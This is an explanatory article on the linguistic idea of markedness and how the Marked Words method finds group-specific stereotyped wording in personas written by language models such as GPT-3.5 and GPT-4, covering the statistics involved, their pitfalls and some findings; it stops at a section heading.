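# Markedness and the detection of stereotypes in text generated by language models, without labelled data

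## What does it mean for a social category to be marked?

Markedness is a term from linguistics for an unequal relation between the members of a pair. Speakers assume the unmarked member by default and have to name the marked one. Linguists first used the term for speech sounds and word endings, and later scholars applied it to people. They argued that "man" and "white" are unmarked in American English, meaning that writers tend to mention a person's race or gender only when the person is not white or not a man.

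Computer scientists have since borrowed the idea to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A researcher asks a model to describe people from a marked group and an unmarked group, then compares the wording. Words that appear in descriptions of Black women but seldom in those of white people or of men are candidates for stereotypes, and the researcher can find them without first making a list of stereotypes. It is harder to tell whether these words really are stereotypes, partly because "marked" has had several meanings over ninety years.

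### From word endings to people

The English plural "cats" is marked by an ending, while the singular "cat" is unmarked. In the handbook entry *Markedness*, Comrie gives the intuition that linguists now attach to the term, which is that when a feature has two values, the unmarked one is more usual, more expected or more natural.

Markedness originally applied to pairs of sounds in which one member has a feature that the other lacks. Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a linguist of the Prague School, studied such pairs in the 1930s. The vocal cords vibrate for "d" but not for "t", so in German "d" is the marked sound. Bybee (2010) recounts in *Markedness* that Trubetzkoy's evidence came from positions where the contrast disappears. Of the two sounds, only "t" can occur at the end of a German syllable, and the sound that can still occur in such a position is the unmarked one.

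Roman Jakobson, Trubetzkoy's colleague, extended the idea to meaning. Russian has *osël*, "donkey", and *oslica*, "female donkey". *Oslica* specifies that the animal is female, while *osël* leaves the sex unspecified, so a speaker can use it for donkeys in general. English "dog" and "bitch" work the same way. In *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, Haspelmath (2006) describes the contrast as one between A and indifference as to whether A or non-A holds, rather than between A and non-A.

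An unmarked word has two readings. It can stand for the whole kind, or it can stand for the opposite of the marked word, as when someone asks "Is that a female donkey?" and is told "No, a donkey". The linguist Linda Waugh later called these the zero-meaning and the minus-meaning. Joseph Greenberg, who turned markedness into a tool for comparing languages, found the same double use in words for people. In Maidu, a language of California, *majdy* means "human being" and also, in practice, a Maidu person. Everyone else needs an extra word, as in *wolem majdy*, a white person, so which group is unmarked depends on who is speaking.

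Jakobson suspected early on that markedness applied beyond grammar. In a 1930 letter to Trubetzkoy, which Wurzel quotes in *On Markedness*, he wrote that the Soviet secret police assumed any given person supported the White Guard unless it could be proved otherwise. Under that assumption, Jakobson remarked, loyalty to the Soviets had become the marked element.

Half a century later, Waugh's *Marked and unmarked* (1982) extended the analysis to gender, race and sexuality, in pairs such as blackness and whiteness, or homosexuality and heterosexuality. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), which brought markedness to the testing of language models, takes from Waugh the observations that masculinity tends to be the default gender, and that American texts typically refer to white people without mentioning race while often stating the race of everyone else.

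Wayne Brekhus brought the distinction into sociology. His book *Marked and Unmarked* (2024) describes it as the contrast between what a society actively accents and what it passively leaves unacknowledged, and illustrates it with Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter*. Hester Prynne's neighbours make her wear an "A" for adulteress, but none of them has to wear "ML" for marital loyalist. Faithful spouses are also a social category, but an unmarked one with almost no name.

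Brekhus (1998) argued in *Sociology of the unmarked* that American sociologists mostly study what is politically salient or uncommon, even though the vast majority of social life is unmarked. This criticism partly applies to work on language models too. A researcher who compares every other group with white men, and then lists what is distinctive about those groups, treats white men as the norm and may never ask what is distinctive about them.

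An unmarked category can become marked. In *Unmarked categories*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2020), gives the example of "hyphenated Americans", who are contrasted with Americans in general, a category that needs no prefix. He cites the blogger Paul Campos's argument that much of Donald Trump's support came from white men who used to be the unmarked category and are now marked as one group among others.

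### Four senses in one word

"Marked" has at least four meanings. It can mean that an expression has extra form, such as an ending or an added adjective. It can also mean that the expression is rarer, or that the thing it describes departs from what people expect. In discussions of race or gender, it usually means that the group has lower status.

The four features of markedness do not always occur together. Compared with "American", "Asian American" has an extra word, is rarer, names someone who departs from expectation, and refers to a group that ranks lower in society. "Male nurse" has the first three features when compared with "nurse", but it hardly shows that men rank below women in society at large. "Bull" is rarer than "cow" but has no added ending or modifier. Women are about half of humanity, so if they are marked, rarity in the population cannot be the reason.

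Haspelmath counted twelve senses of "markedness" in the linguistic literature alone and sorted them into four groups: complexity, difficulty, abnormality, and a correlation among several such properties. He observes that linguists often use one sense without seeming to know that the others exist. None of the twelve refers to lower status, which became part of the meaning when the term was extended to social categories. Nothing in Trubetzkoy's account of consonants supports that addition.

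Haspelmath proposes that linguists drop the term "markedness" altogether. He argues that each of its uses has a plainer substitute, which for words and grammar is mostly frequency. People shorten expressions they use often and add material to those they use rarely. English speakers, for example, call a hen's egg an "egg" and an ostrich's an "ostrich egg". In Haspelmath's counts of English adjectives, "long" occurs 392 times per million words and "short" 198, while "deep" occurs 97 times and "shallow" 15.

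When frequencies change, forms change with them. In several Mayan languages of Chiapas, the word *čih* meant "deer", and when Europeans introduced sheep, speakers called them "cotton deer". Sheep then became the more important animal. Today *čih* means "sheep", and Tzotzil speakers who want to be clear about deer say "wild *čih*". The frequency account predicts this reversal, which is puzzling on a theory that took "deer" to be the unmarked concept.

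Frequency here means frequency in speech. People mention dogs far more often than beetles, although there are far more beetles in the world. Haspelmath leaves it to others to explain why people talk about some things more than others, but the reasons matter for the study of stereotypes.

He also shows that a standard example fits the theory poorly. If "man" were unmarked in the way that "lion" is, the two words should behave alike. An English speaker can say "I saw a lion" of a lioness, or "That lion is a lioness", but cannot use "man" of a woman in these ways. "Man" includes women only in generic statements about humankind, and "king" never includes queens. The grammar of "man" therefore only partly supports the claim that "man" is the unmarked gender in English. The stronger evidence has to come from whom speakers have in mind when they say "person" or "voter".

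For cultural cases, Haspelmath suggests the phrase "default expectation". On most beaches people expect bathing suits and notice nakedness, and on a nudist beach the reverse is true. He thinks this can be described completely without a theory of markedness. He also observes that the secret police in Jakobson's example did not base their expectation on counting. This matters more than he suggests, because a default about people can rest on fear, power or habit as well as on numbers. His later article, *Explaining grammatical coding asymmetries*, still treats "markedness" as unnecessary and uses predictability and efficient coding instead.

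Bybee agrees that many linguists now use "marked" to mean little more than "unusual", and that such a general term loses its scientific value, but she insists that the underlying phenomena are real. In Greenberg's counts of Sanskrit, Latin, Russian and French texts, singular nouns outnumber plurals by about three to one. The singular also tends to have no ending, to be used where number is irrelevant ("The cow is a domestic animal"), to keep more irregular forms, and to appear earlier in children's speech. These properties often occur together, though they need not, and those who want to keep the notion of markedness can point to this pattern. Bybee also lists exceptions. In Dutch, for example, the first person of the verb has no ending, although the theory predicts that the third person should lack one. She concludes that no single explanation covers every case.

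Researchers who study stereotypes can accept most of Haspelmath's argument with little loss, writing "default group" wherever the literature has "unmarked group". But they can no longer infer one sense of "marked" from another. Writers may label a group more often than others without looking down on it, and a word that distinguishes descriptions of women from descriptions of men is not a stereotype merely because women count as the marked gender. Cheng and colleagues build status into their definition of markedness, in which dominant groups are the ones that go without extra explanation and markedness is inseparable from power. That link may well hold for race and gender in American English, but it is a claim about American society and needs its own evidence.

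### Who needs explaining

Psychologists have studied the default assumptions people make when a text leaves something out, mostly without using the linguists' term "markedness". According to *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a review of research on gendered language, readers tend to imagine an unspecified person as a man and as white, and an unspecified man or woman as heterosexual. This happens even with words such as "the applicant", which carry no cue to gender.

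Other work examines how people explain differences between groups. Miller, Taylor and Buck (1991), in *Gender gaps*, told people about alleged differences between men and women among voters, college professors and elementary school teachers, and asked them to explain the differences. The explanations focused on the qualities of women for voters and professors, and on the qualities of men for elementary school teachers. People explained each gap by whichever sex departed from their picture of the typical member, although it could be explained equally well by starting from either sex.

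Participants' focus reversed for teachers, so a general tendency to find women puzzling does not explain the result well. That tendency would have led them to explain every gap by talking about women. The researchers' explanation, which fits better, comes from norm theory, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's psychological account of how people judge a case against a standard that it calls to mind. *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, a systematic review of research on how people describe inequality, explains that a category label evokes an implicit norm, the members who fit it less well stand out, and people look to them to explain the gap.

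*The Electrophysiological Underpinnings of Processing Gender Stereotypes in Language*, a study of brain responses to pronouns, reports Miller and colleagues' conclusion that numerical prevalence is not the main thing that makes a group the norm. Head counts could explain the norm for elementary teachers, most of whom are women, and for professors, most of whom were men in 1991. But women are about half of voters, and the paper reports that when Miller and colleagues asked people to think of a typical voter, most thought of a man.

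The wording of a comparison can also change which group serves as the norm. Bruckmüller, Hegarty and Abele (2012), whose work the Association for Psychological Science summarised in *Language That Reinforces Inequality*, gave 103 people a text about gender differences in leadership. One version used men as the standard and described how women differ from them, while the other used women as the standard. Readers of the first version judged the status difference between the sexes to be larger and more legitimate, and they applied gender stereotypes more readily. The choice of standard had no such effect on another 113 people, who read about gender differences in leisure preferences. The researchers infer that wording matters where a real difference in status already exists. That inference is plausible but not established, because they tested only two topics, which also differ in other ways.

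Together, these findings suggest how marking could come to convey stereotypes. Writers mention a person's group when it departs from what they expect, and they and their readers then use it to explain what the person is like. Over many texts, the marked group becomes associated with certain traits, while members of the unmarked group are still described as individuals with particular jobs and temperaments. A language model trained on such texts could learn this pattern even if no sentence in them were openly prejudiced. None of the experiments tested that last step, which has to be shown using text that models generate.

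### What counts as a stereotype

In most of this research, a stereotype is more than a common belief about a group. Cheng and colleagues require documented evidence that a trait is broadly associated with a demographic group, and the association must also support existing social hierarchies. Even if people widely associate the Dutch with bicycles, that belief is not a stereotype in this sense unless it helps to keep a group in a lower social position.

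The definition covers flattering traits as well as unflattering ones. A positive stereotype uses favourable words, such as "resilient" for Black women, but it can still do harm. If Black women are thought to be able to bear anything by nature, what they have to bear looks less like a problem. A program that searches text for insults or negative sentiment will miss such words, which is one reason researchers wanted another approach.

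Essentialism is the broader habit of treating members of a group as defined by a few fixed traits. A story in which everything an Asian woman does comes from her ancestral heritage is essentialist, even if it contains no unkind words and no traits that would appear on a list of stereotypes.

Researchers often study such habits by collecting personas, which are descriptions of imagined members of named groups, written by people or by models. Cheng and colleagues obtained theirs with requests such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Asian women are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by two or more attributes. Such groups need separate study because the stereotypes of Asian women, for example, are not simply those of Asians added to those of women.

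Other methods compare meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts. A program computes the numbers from the contexts in which words occur, so words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which approaches 1 for words that always occur in the same contexts. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* applied this measure to 538 words for traits that people commonly use to describe one another, such as "extroverted", and found them somewhat closer to words for men than to words for women.

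Unsupervised detection looks for whatever distinguishes one set of texts from another. Unlike a supervised method, it doesn't learn from examples that people have labelled, such as sentences tagged "stereotype" or "not a stereotype". In this research, it also doesn't use a lexicon, which is a fixed list of words that count as signs of a stereotype. People still decide which groups to compare and, in most studies, which group to treat as the default.

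### Why researchers wanted to do without labels

Older tests for stereotypes in language models rely on stereotypes written down in advance. StereoSet gives a model several ways to complete a passage about a group, including one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it, and records which the model ranks highest. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and measures which the model treats as more probable. BBQ, a question-answering test, pairs a scene involving people from different groups with a question, such as which of them did something wrong. In some items the scene doesn't provide the answer, and a model that names one of the people instead of answering that it cannot tell has relied on a stereotype.

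Anyone can repeat tests of this kind, compare two models on the same items, and see exactly which item a model failed. But the tests cover only the stereotypes their authors thought of, for the groups they chose. Cheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between specifying a fixed set of stereotypes for particular groups and covering a wider range of both. They cite a comparison by Cao and colleagues (2022) in which no existing method met more than three of five requirements for a good measure: it should extend to new groups, rest on social science, use natural language, capture specific stereotypes, and cover them exhaustively.

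More recently, the best models have made so few mistakes on the tests that the scores no longer distinguish them. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, cites a score of 99.7% on BBQ for Anthropic's Claude Opus. It names Claude 4.6 Opus and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 as models that saturate such benchmarks.

The high scores are partly good news, because a model that declines to guess which of two strangers committed the theft is better than one that guesses by race. But answering BBQ correctly requires the ability to recognise a stereotype presented in a question. Le Jeune and colleagues distinguish this ability from what a model produces when it writes freely, which is closer to how people use models. A model can recognise stereotypes in questions and still produce them in its own writing.

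Free-form text also raises a problem of scale. No rater would flag a single story in which a woman works as an office administrator. If a model gives that job to women far more often than to other characters, the difference suggests a stereotype, but it is visible only across many stories. Le Jeune and colleagues criticise much earlier work on free-form text for scoring outputs one at a time and looking for openly harmful ones, which current models rarely produce. Comparing whole sets of texts avoids this problem and needs no prior list.

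This wider reach has drawbacks. Cheng and colleagues say their method meets four of the five requirements but is not exhaustive, because a comparison finds only the patterns in the texts collected. A more serious problem is that many of the differences it finds are harmless. In the stories that Le Jeune and colleagues gathered, characters who work in agriculture tend to live in the countryside, and characters in manual trades tend to be men. Both associations pass the same statistical test. The researchers declined to judge which associations were harmful, reasoning that their labels would bring in their own cultural assumptions. Instead, they asked 247 people in Britain and the models that had written the stories.

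## How can a program find group-specific words without labelled examples?

Marked Words, the statistical step of the Marked Personas method, compares how often each word occurs in descriptions of a marked group and of an unmarked group. It lists the words whose frequencies differ by more than chance would easily explain.

Almost every word will be slightly more common in one set of texts than in the other, so the method needs a rule for deciding which differences matter. Cheng and colleagues took theirs from political science, where Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) developed it in *Fightin' Words* to find the words that distinguish Democratic from Republican speeches in the US Senate.

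### The procedure

The researcher first chooses the marked groups and their unmarked counterparts. Cheng and colleagues crossed five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and white) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary) to get 15 groups, and they treated white people and men as the unmarked groups. They gave each model the same six prompts for every group, changing only the label, and collected 15 answers to each prompt, for a total of 90 personas per group from each model. Since only the label varies, a systematic difference in wording has to come from the label.

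Next, the program counts the words in each set of texts and computes a z-score for every word, which is the difference in the word's use between the sets divided by the amount that difference would typically vary by chance. It keeps the words with a z-score above 1.96. For a group defined by one attribute, such as Black people, the program only needs to compare the group's personas with the white personas. For an intersectional group, such as Black women, it compares the group's personas with all the white personas and separately with all the personas of men, and keeps only the words that score above 1.96 in both comparisons.

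Cheng and colleagues intend this intersection rule to find patterns specific to combinations of race and gender, but it can also select words that apply to women of every race. Two thirds of the white personas describe men or nonbinary people, so a word that a model uses for all women will distinguish Black women from white people as well as from men. The word "her" passes both comparisons and is first in the list for Black women. To find words specific to Black women, a researcher would also have to compare their personas with those of white women and Black men.

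The rule also has a graded form that needs no cutoff. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, ranks words by the smaller of their two z-scores, so a word ranks near the top only if it scores high in both comparisons.

### Why raw counts and ratios mislead

Monroe and colleagues first tried the obvious measures on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's raw counts from the other's, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words because Republicans had spoken more. Dividing each count by the party's total number of words removes that bias, but "to" then dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one, because very common words have room for large differences. Gallagher, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, point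 out that the difference for a rare word can't exceed the word's frequency, however distinctive the word is.

Many analysts respond by deleting common function words first. Monroe and colleagues think this is the wrong diagnosis. It would remove "her", which clearly has political content in a debate on abortion, and raise the ranking of "Senate", which is just a frequent word that Democrats happened to use more.

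Ratios err in the other direction, by favouring rare words. The odds of a Republican using the informative stem "babi" (from "baby" and "babies") were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for "April" they were 7.4 times. A word that only one party used has an infinite ratio. When Monroe and colleagues added a small constant to every count to avoid this, the most partisan words included "Chines" and "bankruptci". The second appeared because a Democratic senator had proposed changing bankruptcy law to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from escaping their fines, but it doesn't define the dispute. Setting a minimum frequency doesn't solve the problem, because the words just above the minimum then have the most extreme ratios.

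When a program compares how often a word appears in texts about two groups, the difference between the two frequencies is noisiest for common words, and their ratio is noisiest for rare ones. If the program ranks words without accounting for this noise, the top of the list will be mostly common words when it uses differences and mostly rare words when it uses ratios.

### The formula

For a given word *w*, let $y_i$ be the number of times it occurs in the texts about group *i*, and $n_i$ the total number of words in those texts, with $y_j$ and $n_j$ for group *j*. Monroe and colleagues estimate the difference in usage as

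$$\delta = \log\frac{y_i+\alpha_w}{n_i+\alpha_0-y_i-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y_j+\alpha_w}{n_j+\alpha_0-y_j-\alpha_w}$$

Each fraction is the word's odds in one group, meaning its count divided by the count of all other words. The difference between the two logarithms is the log-odds ratio. It is positive if the word is more frequent in group *i*'s texts and zero if it is equally frequent in both groups' texts.

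The two alphas come from the prior, which expresses how often we expect each word to occur before looking at the groups. The prior works like a third text that the program adds to both sides. $\alpha_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in this text, and $\alpha_0$ is the text's total length. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior, after a probability distribution for proportions that add up to one. An informative prior follows real word frequencies, so "the" gets far more of these extra occurrences than "nuclear".

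The variance of the estimate and the z-score are approximately

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{y_i+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{y_j+\alpha_w}, \qquad z=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

The variance is large when the counts are small, so dividing by its square root moves rare words down the ranking.

Suppose the two groups' texts and the prior each contain 10,000 words. A word occurs four times in one group, never in the other, and once in the prior. Its log-odds ratio would be infinite without the prior but is 1.6 with it. The standard deviation is 1.1, so the z-score is about 1.5, which is below the cutoff.

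The prior also lowers the scores of very common words. If "the" occurs 600 times in one group and 500 in the other, its z-score is 3.2 without a prior and 2.3 with a prior in which it occurs 550 times. In the abortion speeches, the informative prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republicans' top 20, and stems such as "infant", "brutal" and "brain" replaced them.

Researchers have to decide which texts supply the prior and how much weight to give it. Monroe and colleagues used Senate speeches on all topics, scaled to 500 words per party per day. Cheng and colleagues use the other texts in their dataset, which are mostly about other marked groups. This makes it harder to detect a trait that a model gives to every group except white people, which is the kind of pattern that markedness would predict. For example, a word that occurs 20 times in texts about Black people and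 twice in texts about white people, with the same totals as before, has a z-score of 2.7 and passes if it occurs 10 times in the prior. If the word is also common in the descriptions of Asian, Latine and Middle Eastern people, so that it occurs 60 times in the prior, its z-score is 1.5 and it fails.

Other researchers build the prior from everything they have collected. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which studies caste and religion in stories written by models, combines all the stories. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, a study of the comments that models write on school essays, pool the two sets they compare. Monroe and colleagues concede that using the same data in the prior and in the test is not strictly legitimate, but note that nearly all the information in their own prior came from other speeches. Tan and colleagues' prior consists entirely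 of the texts they compare. This pulls both groups towards their common average, which makes the test stricter.

### A worked example

As an example with invented counts, suppose a model's texts about Black women, about white people and about men each contain 10,000 words. The word "resilience" occurs 40 times in the texts about Black women, 5 times in those about white people, and 10 times in a prior of 10,000 words.

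The odds for Black women are 50 to 19,950, and for white people 15 to 19,985. The difference between their logarithms is

$$\delta=\log\frac{50}{19{,}950}-\log\frac{15}{19{,}985}\approx 1.21$$

The variance is 1/50 + 1/15, or about 0.087, and its square root is 0.294. Dividing 1.21 by 0.294 gives a z-score of about 4.1, so "resilience" passes the test in the comparison with white people.

"Resilience" occurs 25 times in the texts about men. The odds are 35 to 19,965, the log-odds ratio is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.22, which gives a z-score of about 1.6. The word fails this comparison, so the program leaves it off the list for Black women.

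In these invented texts the word is 60% more common for Black women than for men, but 10,000 words are too few to rule out chance. Its absence from the list therefore does not mean that the model uses it equally for both groups. With twice as much text at the same rates (80 occurrences against 50) and the same prior, the z-score would be about 2.4 and the word would make the list.

The length of a list therefore depends on both how much text the researcher collected and how differently the model writes about the group. This matters when researchers use the length to measure bias. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) count the marked words for each group and treat a higher count as a possible sign that the model's descriptions of that group differ more from its descriptions of the unmarked group. They sampled 100 responses for every persona prompt, which keeps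 the counts roughly comparable. They also acknowledge that not every marked word is tied to a stereotype.

Tan and colleagues tested how much text they needed. They had models comment on 600 essays, telling them different things about the student each time, and repeated the analysis with samples that grew by 100 essays at a time. With 300 essays per condition, about 90% of the top 20 words were statistically significant, and with 600 all of them were.

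### Words that pass by chance

A z-score of 1.96 is the conventional threshold for a single test, but Marked Words runs one test for every word in the vocabulary. If two groups did not differ, about 2.5% of words would still score above 1.96. In one comparison with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, about 125 words would falsely seem distinctive of the marked group, and another 125 of the unmarked group.

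Cheng and colleagues describe no correction for this, but their code is public in the GitHub account myracheng, so anyone can check whether the program applies one. Tan and colleagues do not describe one either, though they drop words that occur fewer than 30 times and focus on words that are significant for more than one of their four models.

The figure of 125 assumes that chance alone gives the z-scores a standard deviation of one, but an informative prior makes them smaller. If the prior is as long as each group's texts and contains a word at its usual rate, a chance difference produces a z-score about 30% smaller. The cutoff of 1.96 then works like a cutoff of about 2.8, and about 14 words pass by chance instead of 125. With a longer prior, even fewer pass, but the test misses more real differences.

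The intersection rule also reduces false discoveries, but by less than it would if the two comparisons were independent. In that case, a word would have a 2.5% chance of passing each, and only about three words in 5,000 would pass both. But both comparisons use the same texts about Black women, so if "garden" happens to appear unusually often in those texts, it will look distinctive against both white people and men. For three groups with equal amounts of text, and leaving the prior aside, about 23 words in 5,000 would pass both tests by chance. The overlap is greater in Cheng and colleagues' data, which have only 90 personas of Black women per model, against 270 of white people and 450 of men. Chance variation in the smallest set therefore dominates both comparisons, and the personas of white men belong to both of the larger sets.

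Stricter corrections are easy to add. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 5,000 words, this raises the z-score cutoff to about 4.4, which excludes even "resilience", with its score of 4.1 in the comparison with white people. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false discoveries on the list rather than trying to prevent them all. It uses each word's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. It ranks the words from smallest p-value to largest and allows larger p-values further down the ranking. "Resilience" has a p-value of about 0.00004 and would pass if at least four other words had smaller ones.

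*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an audit of bias in language models, corrects for multiple testing within each comparison using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and reports only the words that remain significant. It does not correct across its nine domains or across models, so it treats patterns that span domains as descriptive.

None of these corrections addresses the z-score's assumption that each word in a text is drawn independently, known as the bag-of-words assumption. In real text, words cluster. A persona that mentions resilience once may mention it three more times because it has become the theme. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, writes that linguists know this well but routinely ignore what it implies for tests of this kind. Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, considers classical significance tests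 inappropriate for collections of text because the words in them are not random samples. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping* reports that the bag-of-words assumption makes many words look unexpectedly frequent.

If the 40 occurrences of "resilience" came from 10 personas that used it four times each, and the word clustered the same way elsewhere, the z-score of 4.1 would overstate the strength of the evidence about twofold. This problem is especially likely with personas from one model, because a model that answers the same prompt 15 times tends to reuse phrases.

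One remedy is to count the texts that contain a word instead of its occurrences. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) computes log-odds from the share of documents that contain a word, because it studies how widely people use the word rather than how often. This also suits the study of stereotypes, where how many Black women a model describes as resilient matters more than how often it repeats the word about one of them.

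Mildenberger's alternative is a permutation test. The program shuffles the group labels among whole texts many times, recomputes the difference after each shuffle, and checks how often a shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Because each text is relabelled as a unit, its clusters stay intact.

Researchers can also check for false discoveries. Monroe and colleagues ran a stricter version of their method, with a prior that sets most differences to exactly zero, on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams. They expected no partisan content there and found only a handful of words with very small differences. A similar test for personas could split the descriptions of one group into two random halves and run Marked Words on them, since every word on the resulting list would be a false alarm.

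Cheng and colleagues partly guard against chance results by showing which words pass the cutoff for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models. Chance variation in one model's texts is unlikely to recur in the other's, so a word that passes for both is more trustworthy than one near the cutoff for a single model.

### Two other ways to rank words

Cheng and colleagues checked their lists with two other methods. One is a support vector machine, a program that learns to sort texts into two classes. They represented each persona by the relative frequencies of its words and trained the program to separate one group's personas from everyone else's. The program gives each word a weight and scores a text by adding up its weighted word frequencies. Training finds the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. The words with the largest weights contribute most to identifying the group.

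Cheng and colleagues first removed pronouns and direct references to race, ethnicity and gender, because these explicit labels would make the task trivial. They describe this step only for the classifier, and the lists from Marked Words contain words like "asian" and "she", which come almost directly from the prompt. Lutz and colleagues remove labels repeated from the prompt before they run either method.

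A classifier, unlike Marked Words, can be tested on texts it has not seen. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on 80% of the personas and tested it on the rest. Its average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5, and they conclude that the groups are easy to tell apart. But if these figures are shares of correct yes-or-no answers, they should be compared with the accuracy of a program that always answers "no". Asked whether a persona described a Black woman, that program would be right 14 times out of 15, or 93% of the time. Asked about a single race, it would be right 80% of the time.

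Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to find group-specific words, because a classifier predicts a senator's party from the words, when it is the party that affects the senator's choice of words. The analyst already knows the party, just as Cheng and colleagues know which group they asked for. The classifier's weights can also be misleading. If "strength" and "resilience" usually occur in the same personas, a classifier may give most of the weight to one of them, and the other will seem unimportant even though it is just as characteristic of the group.

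The second check uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of word frequencies are. The program averages the two sets to make an artificial mixed text and measures how far each set departs from it. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. As Gallagher and colleagues show, one can split the total into a contribution from each word. If a word has relative frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average is $m$, then with equal weight for both texts its contribution is

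$$m\log_2\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{2}\left(p_1\log_2\frac{1}{p_1}+p_2\log_2\frac{1}{p_2}\right)$$

The logarithm of 1/*p* is the word's surprisal, which is higher for rarer words. In the worked example, "resilience" contributes about 0.0011 when it occurs 40 times against 5, and about 0.00013 when it occurs 40 times against 25. The first contribution is roughly nine times as large, so this method also separates the two cases clearly. Contributions are never negative, so finding out which group uses the word more requires looking at the frequencies.

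Neither method has a built-in threshold for significance, so Cheng and colleagues took the top 10 words from each. These overlapped considerably with the top words from Marked Words, which makes it less likely that the lists are a product of one particular formula. The overlap is weaker evidence that the lists describe the model, because all three methods count words in the same personas, and any quirk of the prompts or the sample would affect all three. Cheng and colleagues also warn that Marked Words and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are not interchangeable in general, since only Marked Words uses the rest of the dataset. They attribute the overlap here to the similar prompts, which gave all the groups' personas a similar distribution of words.

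### What word counts miss

All three methods ignore word order, so "The nurse obeyed the doctor" and "The doctor obeyed the nurse" have identical word counts. If a model wrote stories in which women were always rescued and men were always the rescuers, the words "rescued", "he" and "she" could be equally frequent in both sets of stories, and the lists would not show who rescued whom.

A list of top words also doesn't show which words were negated. The top words for nonbinary personas include "feminine" and "masculine", but also "not", "neither" and "nor", so many of these personas may describe what the person is not. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such negations define the group by its difference from the default, though they add that the word "nonbinary", which itself contains a negation, may have prompted the negations.

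A word can also mean different things in different descriptions. "Black" is among the distinguishing words for Asian personas, where it most likely describes hair. "Strong" may refer to muscles in one group's texts and to endurance in another's, so the word could appear equally often in both even though the portrayals differ.

Synonyms cause the opposite problem by dividing one theme among several entries. A model might call one Black woman resilient, another unbreakable and a third tough, and none of the three words might reach the cutoff. When Tan and colleagues compared the top words from two essay topics, the lists for students identified in the prompt by race or gender shared only 24–38% of their words. But the comparison counted only exact matches, and many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms.

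Researchers can fix some of the method's problems without replacing it. Monroe and colleagues reduced words to their stems, so that "speed" and "speeding" counted as one word, and they note that the same formulas work for phrases and for words tagged by part of speech. Counting phrases such as "not feminine" would catch some negations, but it would also increase the number of tests and make each count smaller. Embeddings can group synonyms, but the researcher then no longer has a plain list of words to inspect.

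A comparison also cannot reveal a trait that a model gives to both groups equally often. If it described Black men and white men as athletic at the same rate, "athletic" would have a z-score near zero, even though the word has a different history as a description of Black men.

Someone therefore still has to read the texts. Tan and colleagues reviewed each high-ranking word in the comments where it appeared and discussed it until they agreed on how it was used.

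## What did the method find in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described marked groups largely through appearance, ancestry and hardship, in flattering or neutral words. Descriptions of white people and of men contained more everyday details. The researchers collected 2,700 personas, from GPT-3.5 in December 2022 and from GPT-4 in May 2023. Newer models have since replaced both, but later studies have reused the prompts and statistical methods.

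In one GPT-4 persona, a white man looks in the mirror and notes that his pale skin reddens if he isn't careful with sunscreen, while in another, an Asian woman says her dark brown irises "seem to hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry". The classifier could tell the groups apart partly by learning that blond hair usually means a white persona, so its high accuracy doesn't show that such differences are stereotypes.

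### Models and people on the same task

Cheng and colleagues needed human texts to judge whether the models stereotype more than people do. For *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* (2022), Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea had asked Black and white Americans on a crowdsourcing site to describe themselves, and also to write as someone of the other race and the same gender. In the second task, participants had to convince readers that they were of that race without stating it. White participants used stereotypes and generalisations more than Black participants did, and some of the words that best identified an impersonation were well-known stereotypes.

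Cheng and colleagues included the second task among their six prompts. To measure stereotypes in the human texts and the models' personas, they calculated the percentage of words in each text that were on a list for Black people and the percentage on a list for white people. The lists came from Ghavami and Peplau's *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013), in which American undergraduates listed attributes of various groups.

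By this measure, the models' personas were more stereotyped than the human texts. GPT-4 used words from each list more often in personas of the matching group. But people used a wider range of words from the lists, including hostile ones. Eleven of the listed words, including "criminal", "lazy", "violent" and "unintelligent", never appeared in the models' personas. The models used only listed words that sound favourable, such as "tall" and "athletic".

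The models therefore used stereotyped words more often than people did, but the words were milder. The percentage gives "tall" the same weight as "violent", so a text that calls a man tall twice scores worse than a text of the same length that calls him lazy once. The models also had to portray a named race, whereas people describing themselves were free to ignore theirs, so the texts about imagined people are the fairer comparison. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared newer models' texts with 126 people's self-descriptions, without using this lexicon, and also found the models' texts more positive and more focused on race.

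### White personas with "Black" words

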